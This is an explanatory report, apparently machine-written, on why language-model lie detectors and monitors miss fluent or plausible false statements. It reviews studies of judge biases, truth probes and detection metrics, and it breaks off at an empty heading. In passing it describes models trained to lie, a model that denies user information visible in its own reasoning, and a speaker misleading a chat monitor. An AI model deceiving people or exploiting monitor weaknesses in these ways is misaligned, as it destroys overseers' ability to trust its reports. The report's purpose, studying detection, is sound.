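# Why language models miss false statements in conversation: surface coherence, plausibility and consistency checks

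## What counts as catching a false statement in conversation

Lie detection by language model means asking a model such as GPT or Llama whether something a person or another model has said is false, or whether the speaker is lying. People already use language models for fact-checking and content moderation, and AI safety researchers hope to use them to audit and monitor other AI systems. The *speaker* is the person or model whose statements are being judged, and the *detector* is the language model that judges them. A *monitor* is a detector in ongoing use that reads conversations as they happen or afterwards. The *record* is whatever one can check a statement against: earlier turns of the conversation, documents, logs, or established facts.

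Critics of these detectors often say that they miss false statements that read well, and that they do so because they respond to how a statement reads and do not check it against the record. The first claim could easily be true and the second false. A detector might miss such statements for a reason unrelated to how well they read, and the remedy would then be different.

The first half has decent support, at least for older models. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* collected 4,800 verdicts from eight language models and found truth bias, a tendency to call statements honest more often than they are. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, showed less of this bias than the other models but more than people do. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, found the same bias in Mistral-7B, LLaMA-8B, Qwen-14B and GPT-4o-mini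 when they gave each model a written text and a simple prompt. The models were often right when they labeled a text deceptive, but they missed most of the deceptive texts. One writer in the study argued, contrary to their own belief, that camels store water in their humps and that the fat in the humps is a popular misconception. Mistral-7B labeled the text non-deceptive and said in its response that the writer was correcting an error.

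It is harder to establish why the model missed lies. Velutharambath and her co-authors asked for a short reason with every verdict and sorted the reasons Mistral-7B gave for the lies it missed. Honest tone, expressions of emotion, and "consistency and coherence" were among the most common, and on several datasets the model also cited factual accuracy. These reasons fit the diagnosis, but they fit equally well with a rival one, that the model mistakes what is plausible for what is honest. The reason a model gives may also have little to do with what produced its verdict.

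### Six pumps and a plant log

In a hypothetical chat, a contractor who maintains the cooling-water pumps at a plant reports to the manager. In turn 1 the contractor writes, "I inspected all six pumps on Monday." In turn 4, while apologising for a late invoice, the contractor mentions spending all of Monday in another city. In turn 7 the contractor reports that pump 4 read 3.1 bar during the inspection, but the plant log shows 2.1 bar for the same pump at the same time. In turn 9 the contractor adds that pump 2 sounded a little rough. Every sentence is fluent, and nothing in the chat sounds out of place.

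A detector can find the contradiction about Monday from the conversation alone, by comparing turn 1 with turn 4. The contradiction does not show which statement is false. The contractor may never have seen the pumps, or may have inspected them and taken the trip on Tuesday. It also matters that one person made both statements. If the manager had said that the contractor was away on Monday, the two people would only be disagreeing. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) presents a test for dialogue models based on the principle that different speakers may hold different opinions, but a speaker should not contradict their own earlier words.

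A detector can't check the pressure reading from the chat alone, so it needs the log to have a fair chance. With the log, the mismatch is obvious, and the contractor's figure is wrong if the plant's sensor works. But 3.1 and 2.1 differ by only one digit, and someone could honestly misread the gauge, so the mismatch doesn't establish that the contractor lied.

Nobody recorded the noise from pump 2, and no other turn bears on it. The right answer is that one cannot tell, and a detector that must choose between "honest" and "lying" can only guess. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) notes that text written by language models can be fluent and persuasive while its claims are false, unsupported or inconsistent with one another. The contractor's chat has an example of each.

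### Mistakes, lies and misleading truths

A statement is false if it does not match the facts, whatever the speaker thinks. If the speaker believes it, the falsehood is an honest mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) lists four conditions in the traditional definition of lying: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner under interrogation tells his captors that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing him to be somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so the prisoner lied even though his statement was true.

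So a perfect fact-checker would clear Sartre's prisoner, who meant to lie but happened to tell the truth, and flag a contractor who had only misread a gauge. For this reason, Velutharambath and colleagues label deception without checking the facts. They ask writers what they believe, and count a text as deceptive if it argues for the opposite. Under that rule, someone who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth but writes the opposite to look informed has written a deceptive sentence, even though it is true.

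Philosophers dispute nearly every part of the traditional definition. Some drop the intention to deceive because of cases like the student who denies cheating to a dean who already knows the truth but won't punish anyone without a confession. The traditional definition also requires that a lie be addressed to the person it is meant to deceive, which excludes some deceptive statements. If two people know the FBI is tapping their phone, and one tells the other a false pick-up time to mislead the agents, the speaker has not lied to the agents under this definition. A contractor who knows that a monitor reads the chat could mislead it in the same way, and whether the statement strictly counted as a lie would matter little to whoever runs the monitor. For this report, it is enough to define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false but wants someone to believe.

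Deception is wider than lying. It means causing a false belief on purpose, and it succeeds only if the hearer comes to hold that belief, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. A speaker can deceive by leaving something out, or by choosing a true statement that will lead the hearer to a false conclusion. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives the example of a Mr Bronston, who was asked under oath whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts. He answered that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it led the examiner to conclude that he had never had a personal account, when he had. Monitoring that relies on a detector that looks only for false statements would miss this kind of deception.

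It is hard to establish what a person believes, and harder to establish what a language model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a model as lying when it makes a false statement that it believes to be false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is therefore lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might produce the words by reflex, without any belief about the sky's color. The researchers examined seven families of "model organisms", which are models that other researchers had trained to misbehave so that detectors could be tested on them. They found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs that would make their false statements lies.

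Their own replacements, built on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, write out their reasoning before they answer. One of them notes there that the user is female and uses feminine endings when it translates the user's sentence into French. When the user then asks, it denies having any information about the user's gender. This is unusually good evidence of a lie, but it is available only when someone can read the model's reasoning. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) offers a rougher test, which treats consistent errors as a sign of a mistaken belief and inconsistency that serves some end as a sign of deception. For readers who doubt that models have beliefs or intentions, Berger cites a definition that requires neither, under which an AI system deceives if it causes false beliefs because those beliefs serve its goals.

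### How a statement reads and whether it holds up

Four more terms describe what a detector might be responding to. *Fluency* is how smoothly and grammatically a text reads. *Surface coherence* is how well the sentences seem to follow from one another, whether or not they are true. *Plausibility* is how well a statement fits the detector's existing assumptions about the world. *Consistency* is agreement with something specific. A *consistency check* compares a specific claim with a specific item in the record to see whether both can be true.

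Fluency, surface coherence, plausibility and consistency are easy to confuse. Fluency is a property of single sentences, and surface coherence is a property of how sentences connect, so a series of fluent sentences can still be a jumble. A story can have surface coherence throughout and still be inconsistent because it contradicts the log or itself. A fluent sentence can also be implausible. "Pump 4 read 310 bar" is as well formed as the contractor's version, but absurd for a cooling-water pump. Plausibility and consistency cause the most confusion. Checking plausibility means comparing the claim with general expectations about pumps, while checking consistency means comparing it with the log entry for pump 4.

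The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Roy Sorensen's distinction between narrow and wide plausibility. A claim has narrow plausibility if someone with nothing else to go on might believe it, and wide plausibility if it is credible on all the evidence one has. "I inspected all six pumps on Monday" remains narrowly plausible throughout, but it loses wide plausibility at turn 4, and only for a reader who remembers turn 1.

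People also confuse these qualities. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), three experts and five crowd workers gave each of a large set of machine-written news summaries separate scores from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency with the source article. One summary, about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover, read well but got the story wrong, and the experts gave it 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. Another summary of the same article repeated words ("caught on camera camera camera") but had its facts right, and the experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency. The crowd workers gave the first summary 3.4 for both qualities and mistook the repetitions in the second for factual errors. Over the whole set, their scores had almost no correlation with the experts'.

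Language models that act as judges have a similar problem, which Li and Chaturvedi (2026) measured in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*. They separated texts that human raters scored about the same on every quality from texts whose scores diverged, like the two summaries of the palace guard. A judge that scores consistency independently of other qualities should agree with the humans equally well on both groups. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B on the same news summaries. When the models analyzed a whole summary in writing and then scored its consistency, the correlation with human scores differed between the groups by 12 to 22 points out of 100. When they instead broke each summary into small claims and checked every claim against the article, the difference shrank to 5 or 6 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

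Only the claim-by-claim procedure is a consistency check. The other procedure gives an overall impression with reasons attached, even though its score is labelled "consistency". Similarly, Mistral-7B often cites "consistency and coherence" when it accepts a lie as true, but the phrase does not show that the model made any comparison.

### Counting hits and misses

In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had language models play Werewolf, a game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and try to talk the others out of suspecting them. The paper does not name the model that played. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players privately judged whether it was.

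| | Speaker admitted deception | Speaker reported honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Observer flagged the statement | 702 hits | 213 false alarms |
| Observer passed the statement | 526 misses | 270 correct passes |

*Precision* is the share of flagged statements that are deceptive (702 of 915, or 77%). *Recall*, or the hit rate, is the share of deceptive statements that the observers flag (702 of 1,228, or 57%). The *false-alarm rate* is the share of honest statements that they flag (213 of 483, or 44%). The paper's summary line gives lower figures for precision (72%) and recall (48%), which do not follow from its counts.

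The players' plain accuracy was 57% (972 correct verdicts out of 1,711), but this measure is a poor guide because it depends on the base rate, the share of lies in the material. Here the base rate is 72%, counting everything that speakers admitted to, so an observer who flagged every statement without reading it would have scored 72%. *Balanced accuracy* removes that advantage by averaging recall with the share of honest statements that the detector correctly passes. On this measure the players again score 57%, while the observer who flags everything scores 50%, the same as guessing. The players also showed truth bias, passing 47% of the statements when only 28% were honest by the speakers' own account.

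All these figures depend on how much suspicion a detector requires before it makes an accusation. *AUROC* avoids this dependence by using graded suspicion scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. It is the probability that a random lie gets a higher suspicion score than a random truth, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The Werewolf players scored between 0.55 and 0.58 across the game's four roles. AUROC is therefore the measure to use for checking whether a detector cannot tell lies from truths or can tell them apart but has a high threshold for accusing.

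Precision depends heavily on the base rate, a weakness that matters outside games. Suppose the same players, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, read 1,000 workplace messages of which 50 are lies. They would catch about 29 of the lies and wrongly flag about 419 honest messages. Their precision would drop from 77% to roughly 6%.

A score also depends on what its labels mean. The speakers in the study by Agarwal and colleagues labelled their own statements, and "deceptive" covered omissions and changes of subject as well as falsehoods. Ordinary villagers, who have no werewolf identity to hide, labelled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that five model judges reached between 60.8% and 70.2% accuracy on speeches from Chinese Werewolf games played by 12 models. Its labels separate wolves from villagers, and nobody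 verified whether each utterance was true, so a judge can be marked correct for flagging a wolf's true remark. The equivalent in the pump chat would be to conclude that the contractor is untrustworthy, but to catch the false statement a detector has to point to Monday or to 3.1 bar.

### Four explanations for the misses

There are four proposed explanations for why detectors pass such statements, and more than one could hold for the same model. The surface explanation is that the detector passes the claim about Monday because the sentence is fluent and the chat is coherent, and it never compares turn 1 with turn 4. The plausibility explanation is that the detector checks the content against its general knowledge of the world, so it accepts 3.1 bar because cooling-water pumps often run at about that pressure. A third, more pessimistic explanation is that the wording of a lie often doesn't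 show that it is one, in which case no reader, human or machine, could do much better than guess without the log. The fourth is that the set-up is at fault, because the model could find the mismatch if someone gave it the log and told it to compare the readings one by one, but people seldom do.

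## The case that models judge by how a statement reads

The surface explanation begins with the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. *Truthful AI* (2021) points out that this teaches the model to imitate what people would write in a given context, and people write plenty of false things. The resulting model is somewhat truthful by default, but it tends to produce statements that are true in a common context and false in the current one. For example, "I inspected all six pumps on Monday" is probably true in most maintenance chats where it appears, but it could easily be false in a particular one.

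People sometimes write a falsehood more often than the truth. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested GPT-3 and other models of the time on 817 questions. The best model answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Its false answers often repeated popular misconceptions, and larger models were less truthful than smaller ones, as one would expect if they had become better at imitating people. Those scores are weak evidence about current models, which go through much more training after the first stage. But they illustrate the first premise of the surface explanation, that a typical falsehood can be more probable than an unusual truth.

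There is a standard way to measure how probable a model finds a text. The model reads one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word) and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens, the average log-probability is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\ldots,u_{i-1})$$

where $u_i$ is the i-th token. The average is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more predictable the text. Researchers often report *perplexity* instead, which is e raised to the power of minus this average. Low perplexity means that the model finds the text easy to predict.

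The formula does not measure truth. Suppose the false sentence "Pump 4 read 3.1 bar during the inspection" is 12 tokens long, and a model without access to the plant log assigns the digit 3 half the probability of the correct digit, 2. The false sentence then scores only about 0.06 lower than the true one (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 12). A spelling mistake elsewhere in the sentence could easily lower the score more.

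According to the surface explanation, a detector's verdict depends heavily on this kind of predictability. Suppose someone shows the model the contractor's chat and asks for one word, "honest" or "lying". Every sentence in the chat is likely and follows naturally from the last, so "honest" is the likely next word. The model can give that answer without writing down what was said in turn 1, finding turn 4 and checking whether both can be true.

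This is hard to dispute as a description of what the set-up requires, but it is still a proposal about what happens inside the model. A model processes the whole conversation before it produces its one word, and it could compare the two turns internally without writing anything. Predictability also depends on the record. If the log entry appears earlier in the same chat, a capable model will give 2.1 a high probability and 3.1 a low one. If the probability of the digit fell from nearly 1 to one in a thousand, the average log-probability for the sentence would drop by almost 0.6. A detector that relied on predictability could therefore still pick up the mismatch, unless differences in style were large enough to mask it.

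### Whether predicting text teaches a model what is true

One objection is that a model has to learn what is true to predict text well. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest how this could happen. Truthful writers share certain features, and so do untruthful ones. A model that works out which kind of writer it is reading can predict the text better, and so acquires something like a concept of truthfulness. In support of this, they could tell from a model's internal state whether its answer would be truthful before it answered. They also found that training a model on one set of facts made it more truthful on unrelated topics.

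Models may have some notion of truth but recognize it partly by recognizing the sort of person who tells it. If so, lies from someone who writes like a reliable engineer will be harder for them to detect.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested more directly whether the training objective favors truth. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the wrong solutions contained random errors. In the other they all followed a single false rule for each type of problem, so that the errors were consistent. He then measured what share of the probability went to the correct solution:

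$$s = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}$$

Here $c$ is the probability the model gave to the correct solution, and $w_1$ to $w_k$ are the probabilities it gave to all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

The largest of these models (86 million parameters) preferred the correct solution 59% of the time when the alternative contained random errors, while the smaller ones showed no preference for it. No model preferred the correct solution when the alternative followed a consistent false rule, and they chose it between 43.5% and 48.8% of the time. Krestnikov attributes the results below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. He originally proposed that models prefer truth because it compresses better than error, but the two experiments he built to show this turned out to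 measure something else. Models did prefer the correct solution over solutions that followed another false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, so making an error consistent doesn't always remove the preference for truth.

Popular misconceptions are much more like the consistent rule than like random slips, and Krestnikov presents his experiment as a controlled form of the *TruthfulQA* result. A rehearsed cover story may also resemble the consistent rule, but that comparison is less certain because the experiment used tiny models that learned arithmetic and algebra and never judged anyone's honesty. The result does not show that large models are unable to tell truth from error.

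### Truth signals that depend on wording

Large models carry signals of truth, which researchers find by training a *probe*, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied how these signals change when a statement looks less like the text a model learned from. They added typos and stray punctuation to true and false statements, reversed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, and used perplexity to measure how unusual the results were. They tested ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3 families.

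Probes of Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple factual statements in their original wording. The score fell steadily as the wording became stranger, and it fell faster when the researchers asked the model directly whether the statement was true instead of using a probe. The decline was about as steep for questions that the model could answer correctly. Scores did not reliably fall less for larger models. On the main probe, they fell most for Llama 3.1 70B and hardly at all for Gemma-3 4B.

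The truth signal therefore depends on form as well as content, as the surface explanation requires. But the signal was strongest for fluent, ordinary sentences, which is awkward for that explanation because a good liar writes such sentences too. Haller and colleagues showed that odd wording makes true and false statements harder to tell apart, not that smooth wording makes a false statement look true. Resemblance to training text also doesn't explain everything they found. Translation into French or Spanish damaged the signal without raising perplexity, and topics with more predictable wording were not consistently more robust. Their statements also concerned general knowledge, whereas a model can't learn from training text where a particular contractor was on Monday.

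### What model judges prefer

More direct evidence comes from language models used as *judges*, which grade or compare other models' answers. Judging the quality of an answer differs from detecting a lie, but a model that rewards style over substance in one task may well do so in the other.

Early work found several biases of this kind. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could all rate an answer higher when it was padded with repetition, although GPT-4 did so much less often. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) used news summaries collected by Fabbri and colleagues and found that GPT-4 favored low-perplexity (more predictable) summaries more than the experts did. The source article's predictability did not affect the experts' scores, but the model judges gave lower scores when the article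 was hard to predict. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) compared eight models with human raters and found the same preference for predictable text, whether or not the judge had written it.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much predictability might explain models' preference for answers from their own family. Models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families made 9,312 judgments of pairs of answers from one another's families. An answer got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from other judges. Answers from a judge's own family were also easier for it to predict, with an average log-probability of −0.69 per token (a probability of about one half), against −1.38 (about one quarter) for answers from other families. Adding predictability to the statistical model shrank the same-family effect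 by 61%.

The gap of 0.69 between the two groups of answers is larger than the drop of almost 0.6 in the pump example, where the model had the log in its context and gave the wrong digit a very low probability. An unfamiliar style could therefore lower the average for an honest speaker's sentence more than a flat contradiction lowers it for a liar's. This would matter a great deal if detectors relied on that average. But Awuni and colleagues claim only that predictability and preference go together, not that predictability caused the preference. Their judges were also choosing the better answer, and predictable answers may differ from others in ways the study did not measure.

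When one answer is right and the other wrong, predictability seems to explain less of a judge's preference. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer written in different languages. For M-Prometheus-14B, a model built for multilingual judging, the correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. The model also preferred English even when the two answers were equally predictable.

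People have a comparable weakness. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes a 1977 experiment in which students rated 60 statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. They rated repeated statements as more valid than new ones, whether the statements were true or false. Psychologists usually explain this by fluency: repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take the ease as a sign of truth. But familiarity also makes people like things more and consider them more important, so the higher truth ratings might be part of a general preference for familiar things. Similarly, a model judge that prefers predictable answers may not be any more likely to rate them as true.

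### Fluent reasoning and wrong answers

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, studied belief more directly. They asked ten judges whether answers to factual and mathematical questions were correct. Each judge saw every answer twice, once alone and once with the reasoning the answering model had written to reach it. The judge had to reply with one word, "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not. "Accepted" below means the judge replied "certain".

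In one example, Qwen3-8B has to identify the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns". It places the song on the wrong album, then concludes that the girl is Amanda Kessel, whom it describes as a fan with a connection to the band. The correct answer is Lisa Stelly, but the model's reasoning after the first mistake is fairly coherent.

The clearest results come from Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct. Acting as judge, Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of all the answers without the accompanying reasoning and 88.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate instead fell from 43.0% to 18.8% when the reasoning was included. The published figures can also be used to calculate how often each judge accepted correct answers and how often it accepted incorrect ones.

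| Judge | Right answers accepted: answer alone | Right answers accepted: with reasoning | Wrong answers accepted: answer alone | Wrong answers accepted: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 96% | 50% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 83% | 30% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% | 75% | 45% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 56% | 29% | 8% |

Qwen3-8B's results fit the surface explanation well. Seeing the reasoning gave it more to check, but it became much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges use the reasoning more selectively. With the reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected far more of the wrong answers, but it also rejected nearly half of the right ones. Its plain accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% because most of the answers were wrong, but its balanced accuracy fell from about 81% to 74%, so by that measure it was no better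 at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A judge that accepts nearly every answer can also score well if most of the answers are correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 94% of the answers were correct, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the reasoning, because it then accepted 99% of them. On a harder set of 140 mathematics answers, half of them wrong, seeing the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%.

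Strong judges accepted many more answers after seeing the reasoning when a stronger model wrote it. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, and 46.4% of its answers were correct. Showing the reasoning raised GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 52.8% to 91.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 48.8% to 69.8%. GPT-4o accepted about 17% of the wrong answers when it saw them alone and about 87% when it also saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect that the reasoning misled the judges because it was so plausible and well structured. They may be right, but plausibility and good structure are different explanations, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

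#### Four sentences about the Earth and the oceans

To isolate the effect of form, Tu and colleagues added four true sentences, irrelevant to the question, to the reasoning. These gave facts such as the length of the Earth's orbit, the freezing point of water and the number of bones in an adult skeleton. They used a different sample of Qwen3-8B's answers, 44.8% of which were correct.

GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the four sentences were added at the start of the reasoning, even though the answers and the facts relevant to them had not changed. The researchers then made the inserted sentences false, for example by saying that the Earth orbits the Sun in 100 days. The rate was 13.4% with one false sentence, 8.6% with two, 7.8% with three and 23.4% with all four. (The printed texts for the last two conditions appear to be swapped, so the 23.4% may belong to three false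 sentences.) Either way, inserting the sentences lowered the rate by about 30 points, while making them false had a smaller and irregular effect.

DeepSeek-V3.1 reacted even more strongly. Its acceptance rate had already fallen to 24.4% with the reasoning intact, and the four true sentences lowered it to 1.0%, so it must have rejected at least 98% of the correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell only from 97.2% to 92.8%, because it accepted almost anything. Placement also mattered, since GPT-4o still accepted 39.2% of answers when the same true sentences came at the end.

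This is the best evidence for the surface explanation, since the researchers changed the text's surface coherence and the models' verdicts changed as a result. The inserted sentences disrupt coherence but are themselves fluent, so the experiment is not evidence about the effect of grammar or polish, although Tu and colleagues describe the result as an effect of fluency.

The judges' responses can also be defended. If a colleague's explanation of who appears in a music video opened with the freezing point of water, one might reasonably trust the answer less. "Uncertain" would then be a sensible reply, particularly as the judges had no option for "probably right, but something odd happened here". The published results for this test give only overall acceptance rates, so they don't show how many of GPT-4o's new rejections were of wrong answers. The test also showed only that breaking up coherent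 reasoning makes judges less likely to accept an answer, whereas the complaint about lie detectors is that coherence makes them more likely to accept one. Qwen3-8B's response to intact reasoning supports that second claim, but the reasoning also gave the judge new content.

Two features of the set-up limit how far the result applies to conversation. First, the judges had to answer immediately, which Tu and colleagues list as a limitation, and the surface explanation predicts that models will fail under exactly that condition. Second, the test used question answering, where the model that wrote the reasoning was usually mistaken rather than lying and had no earlier turns to contradict.

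### Reasons that leave out the cause

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash respond to surface features when they judge texts, and whether their explanations reveal it. The models compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, with a made-up source or date attached to each text. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time with the labels swapped. For Gemini-2.5-Flash the figures were 58% and 42%. GPT-4o also favored answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to an unknown source.

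In their explanations, the judges cited clarity, fluency and completeness, and never mentioned a label. The reply format helps explain this, because the choice came before the reason, and a model that has already written its verdict can only give a reason that fits it.

These shifts don't directly support the surface explanation, because a label is separate from how a statement reads. But they give a concrete reason to doubt the explanations Mistral-7B gave in the study by Velutharambath and colleagues, and equal reason to doubt a detector that cites a factual check.

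*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested style and explanations together, using small versions of Mistral, Zephyr, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 (7 to 9 billion parameters) as judges. The researchers changed the labels on pairs of summaries with the same content, and the judges substantially rewrote their explanations even when they kept the same verdict. The new explanations from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B often echoed the label, while those from the other three models seldom did.

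Tapwal and colleagues then padded one summary with redundant text, or rewrote it in a more confident tone, while keeping its facts the same. When the judges gave a verdict directly, either change shifted 4 to 11 percentage points of their choices toward the altered summary. These changes are closer to what a smooth liar does than anything in the label experiments. Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency increased the shift to 8 to 14 points. The shift fell to 2 points or less when the judge first wrote notes backed by quotations, could not alter them afterwards, and scored the summaries from the notes alone. The researchers report no confidence intervals, so small differences between these figures may mean little.

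### Whether reasoning first removes the bias

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) seems to conflict with the failure of the four criteria. The researchers tested three small Qwen3 models as judges, with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on difficult comparisons from 60% to 79%. When the researchers padded the worse answer, reasoning raised the model's consistency score from 73.9 to 83.5. Across the other biases they tested, such as a note that 90% of people preferred one answer, consistency rose from 83–91% to 91–94%.

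The order of the steps may explain the conflict. Tapwal and colleagues' criteria prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, just as their direct prompt does. A judge that follows it has to consider four headings without writing out any reasoning before the verdict. In both the Qwen3 reasoning mode and the locked notes, the written work comes first. If this reading is right, the two studies agree, and both support the part of the surface explanation that attributes the failures to the missing step. The weakness would also come partly from the instructions, since the same model does better when it has to work before it answers.

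Reasoning did not remove the problem. On the difficult comparisons, it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's consistency against padding only from 59 to 72. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below chance on those comparisons with or without reasoning. A model can also use its reasoning to go over the surface of a text again without checking anything, as Li and Chaturvedi found when models analyzed whole summaries.

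### When the substance matters more than the wording

There is good evidence against the simplest version of the surface explanation, in which judges respond to wording alone. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models argue legal cases before four model judges. In some contests, both advocates were the same model, but only one had a summary of the arguments from the original case. The advocate with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, so better arguments persuaded the judges beyond any effect of eloquence. The summary helped GPT-4o more than GPT-5.1, as one would expect if the weaker advocate had more to gain from being given arguments.

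*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether newer judges, including GPT-5.5 and models from the Gemini, Claude and Gemma families, could tell if documents were up to date. The judges had the texts and a record about them. When the record had a gap, they missed faults they could catch from the texts alone. Rewording the record did not restore any judge's ability to catch these faults, which suggests that the wording had not misled them. The test used only 24 pairs of documents, so it could have missed a small effect.

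Warning the judges that the record was incomplete, or describing it as less authoritative, worked much better. GPT-5.5 and Gemini then caught most or all of the faults they had missed, and Claude caught seven of eight, while Gemma improved little. But the three judges that improved again raised about as many false alarms as they had with the texts alone. They seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without comparing the two item by item.

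## The case that models take a plausible statement for an honest one

A detector could examine a statement's content closely and still accept a lie. On the plausibility explanation, it checks the statement against general knowledge when it should check whether the speaker believes it or whether it fits the record. The contractor's 3.1 bar and the log's 2.1 bar are both ordinary readings for a cooling-water pump, so a detector that checks only against general knowledge will accept either one.

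The same detector would object to 310 bar, but that doesn't help much. How far a statement $s$ should raise suspicion depends on who tends to make it:

$$\frac{P(\text{lie}\mid s)}{P(\text{honest}\mid s)}=\frac{P(s\mid \text{lie})}{P(s\mid \text{honest})}\times\frac{P(\text{lie})}{P(\text{honest})}$$

Someone who invents a reading will choose one that looks right. If invented readings fall near 3.1 bar as often as genuine ones do, the first fraction on the right is 1, and a reading near 3.1 bar is not evidence for or against honesty. A reading of 310 bar may well come from an honest contractor who left out a decimal point.

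Like the surface explanation, this one predicts that detectors will miss fluent, plausible lies. The two explanations make different predictions about honest people who are wrong. A detector that equates accuracy with honesty should classify a sincere defense of a misconception as dishonest, however well written it is, and classify an argument for a truth the writer doesn't believe as honest. Testing this requires texts in which the writer's belief and the accuracy of the claim vary independently.

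### Texts that separate belief from accuracy

In *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?*, Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024) built a German corpus of this kind called DEFABEL, for deception, factuality and belief. They picked 50 questions from *TruthfulQA*, asked 151 people what they believed about each, and kept the 30 that divided opinion most. In a second survey, participants wrote arguments in response to instructions such as "Convince me that eating watermelon seeds will cause indigestion," and only then reported their own belief. The researchers labelled an argument deceptive if it went against the writer's belief or if the writer chose the midpoint of the belief scale, so some of the writers labelled deceptive may only have been unsure.

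| | Argues for a true statement | Argues for a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Honest writer | 159 | 229 |
| Deceptive writer | 217 | 426 |

These counts show that fact-checking could achieve little here. A detector that knew the truth about all 30 statements and flagged every argument for a false one would catch 66% of the deceptive texts but also flag 59% of the honest ones, for a balanced accuracy of 54%.

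Asking writers about their beliefs only after they write can lead to wrong labels. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when they argue against their own view, and they may ease the discomfort by moving their view toward what they argued. A writer could start out disbelieving a statement, come to believe it while arguing for it, and then report believing it, so the corpus would label the text honest.

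Velutharambath and colleagues therefore measured belief both before and after writing in the second version. Each participant saw ten statements, chose the one they believed most strongly, confirmed the choice and gave reasons for it, because people are harder to sway once they have committed to a view. They then wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite, in random order, and rated their belief again. To raise the stakes, the researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said the texts would appear in a public forum. The study produced a German corpus of 968 texts and an English one of 804, each half honest and half deceptive. A perfect fact-checker that labelled true claims honest and false ones deceptive would get both texts right if the writer believed the true statement, and both wrong if the writer believed the misconception.

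### What the wording gives away

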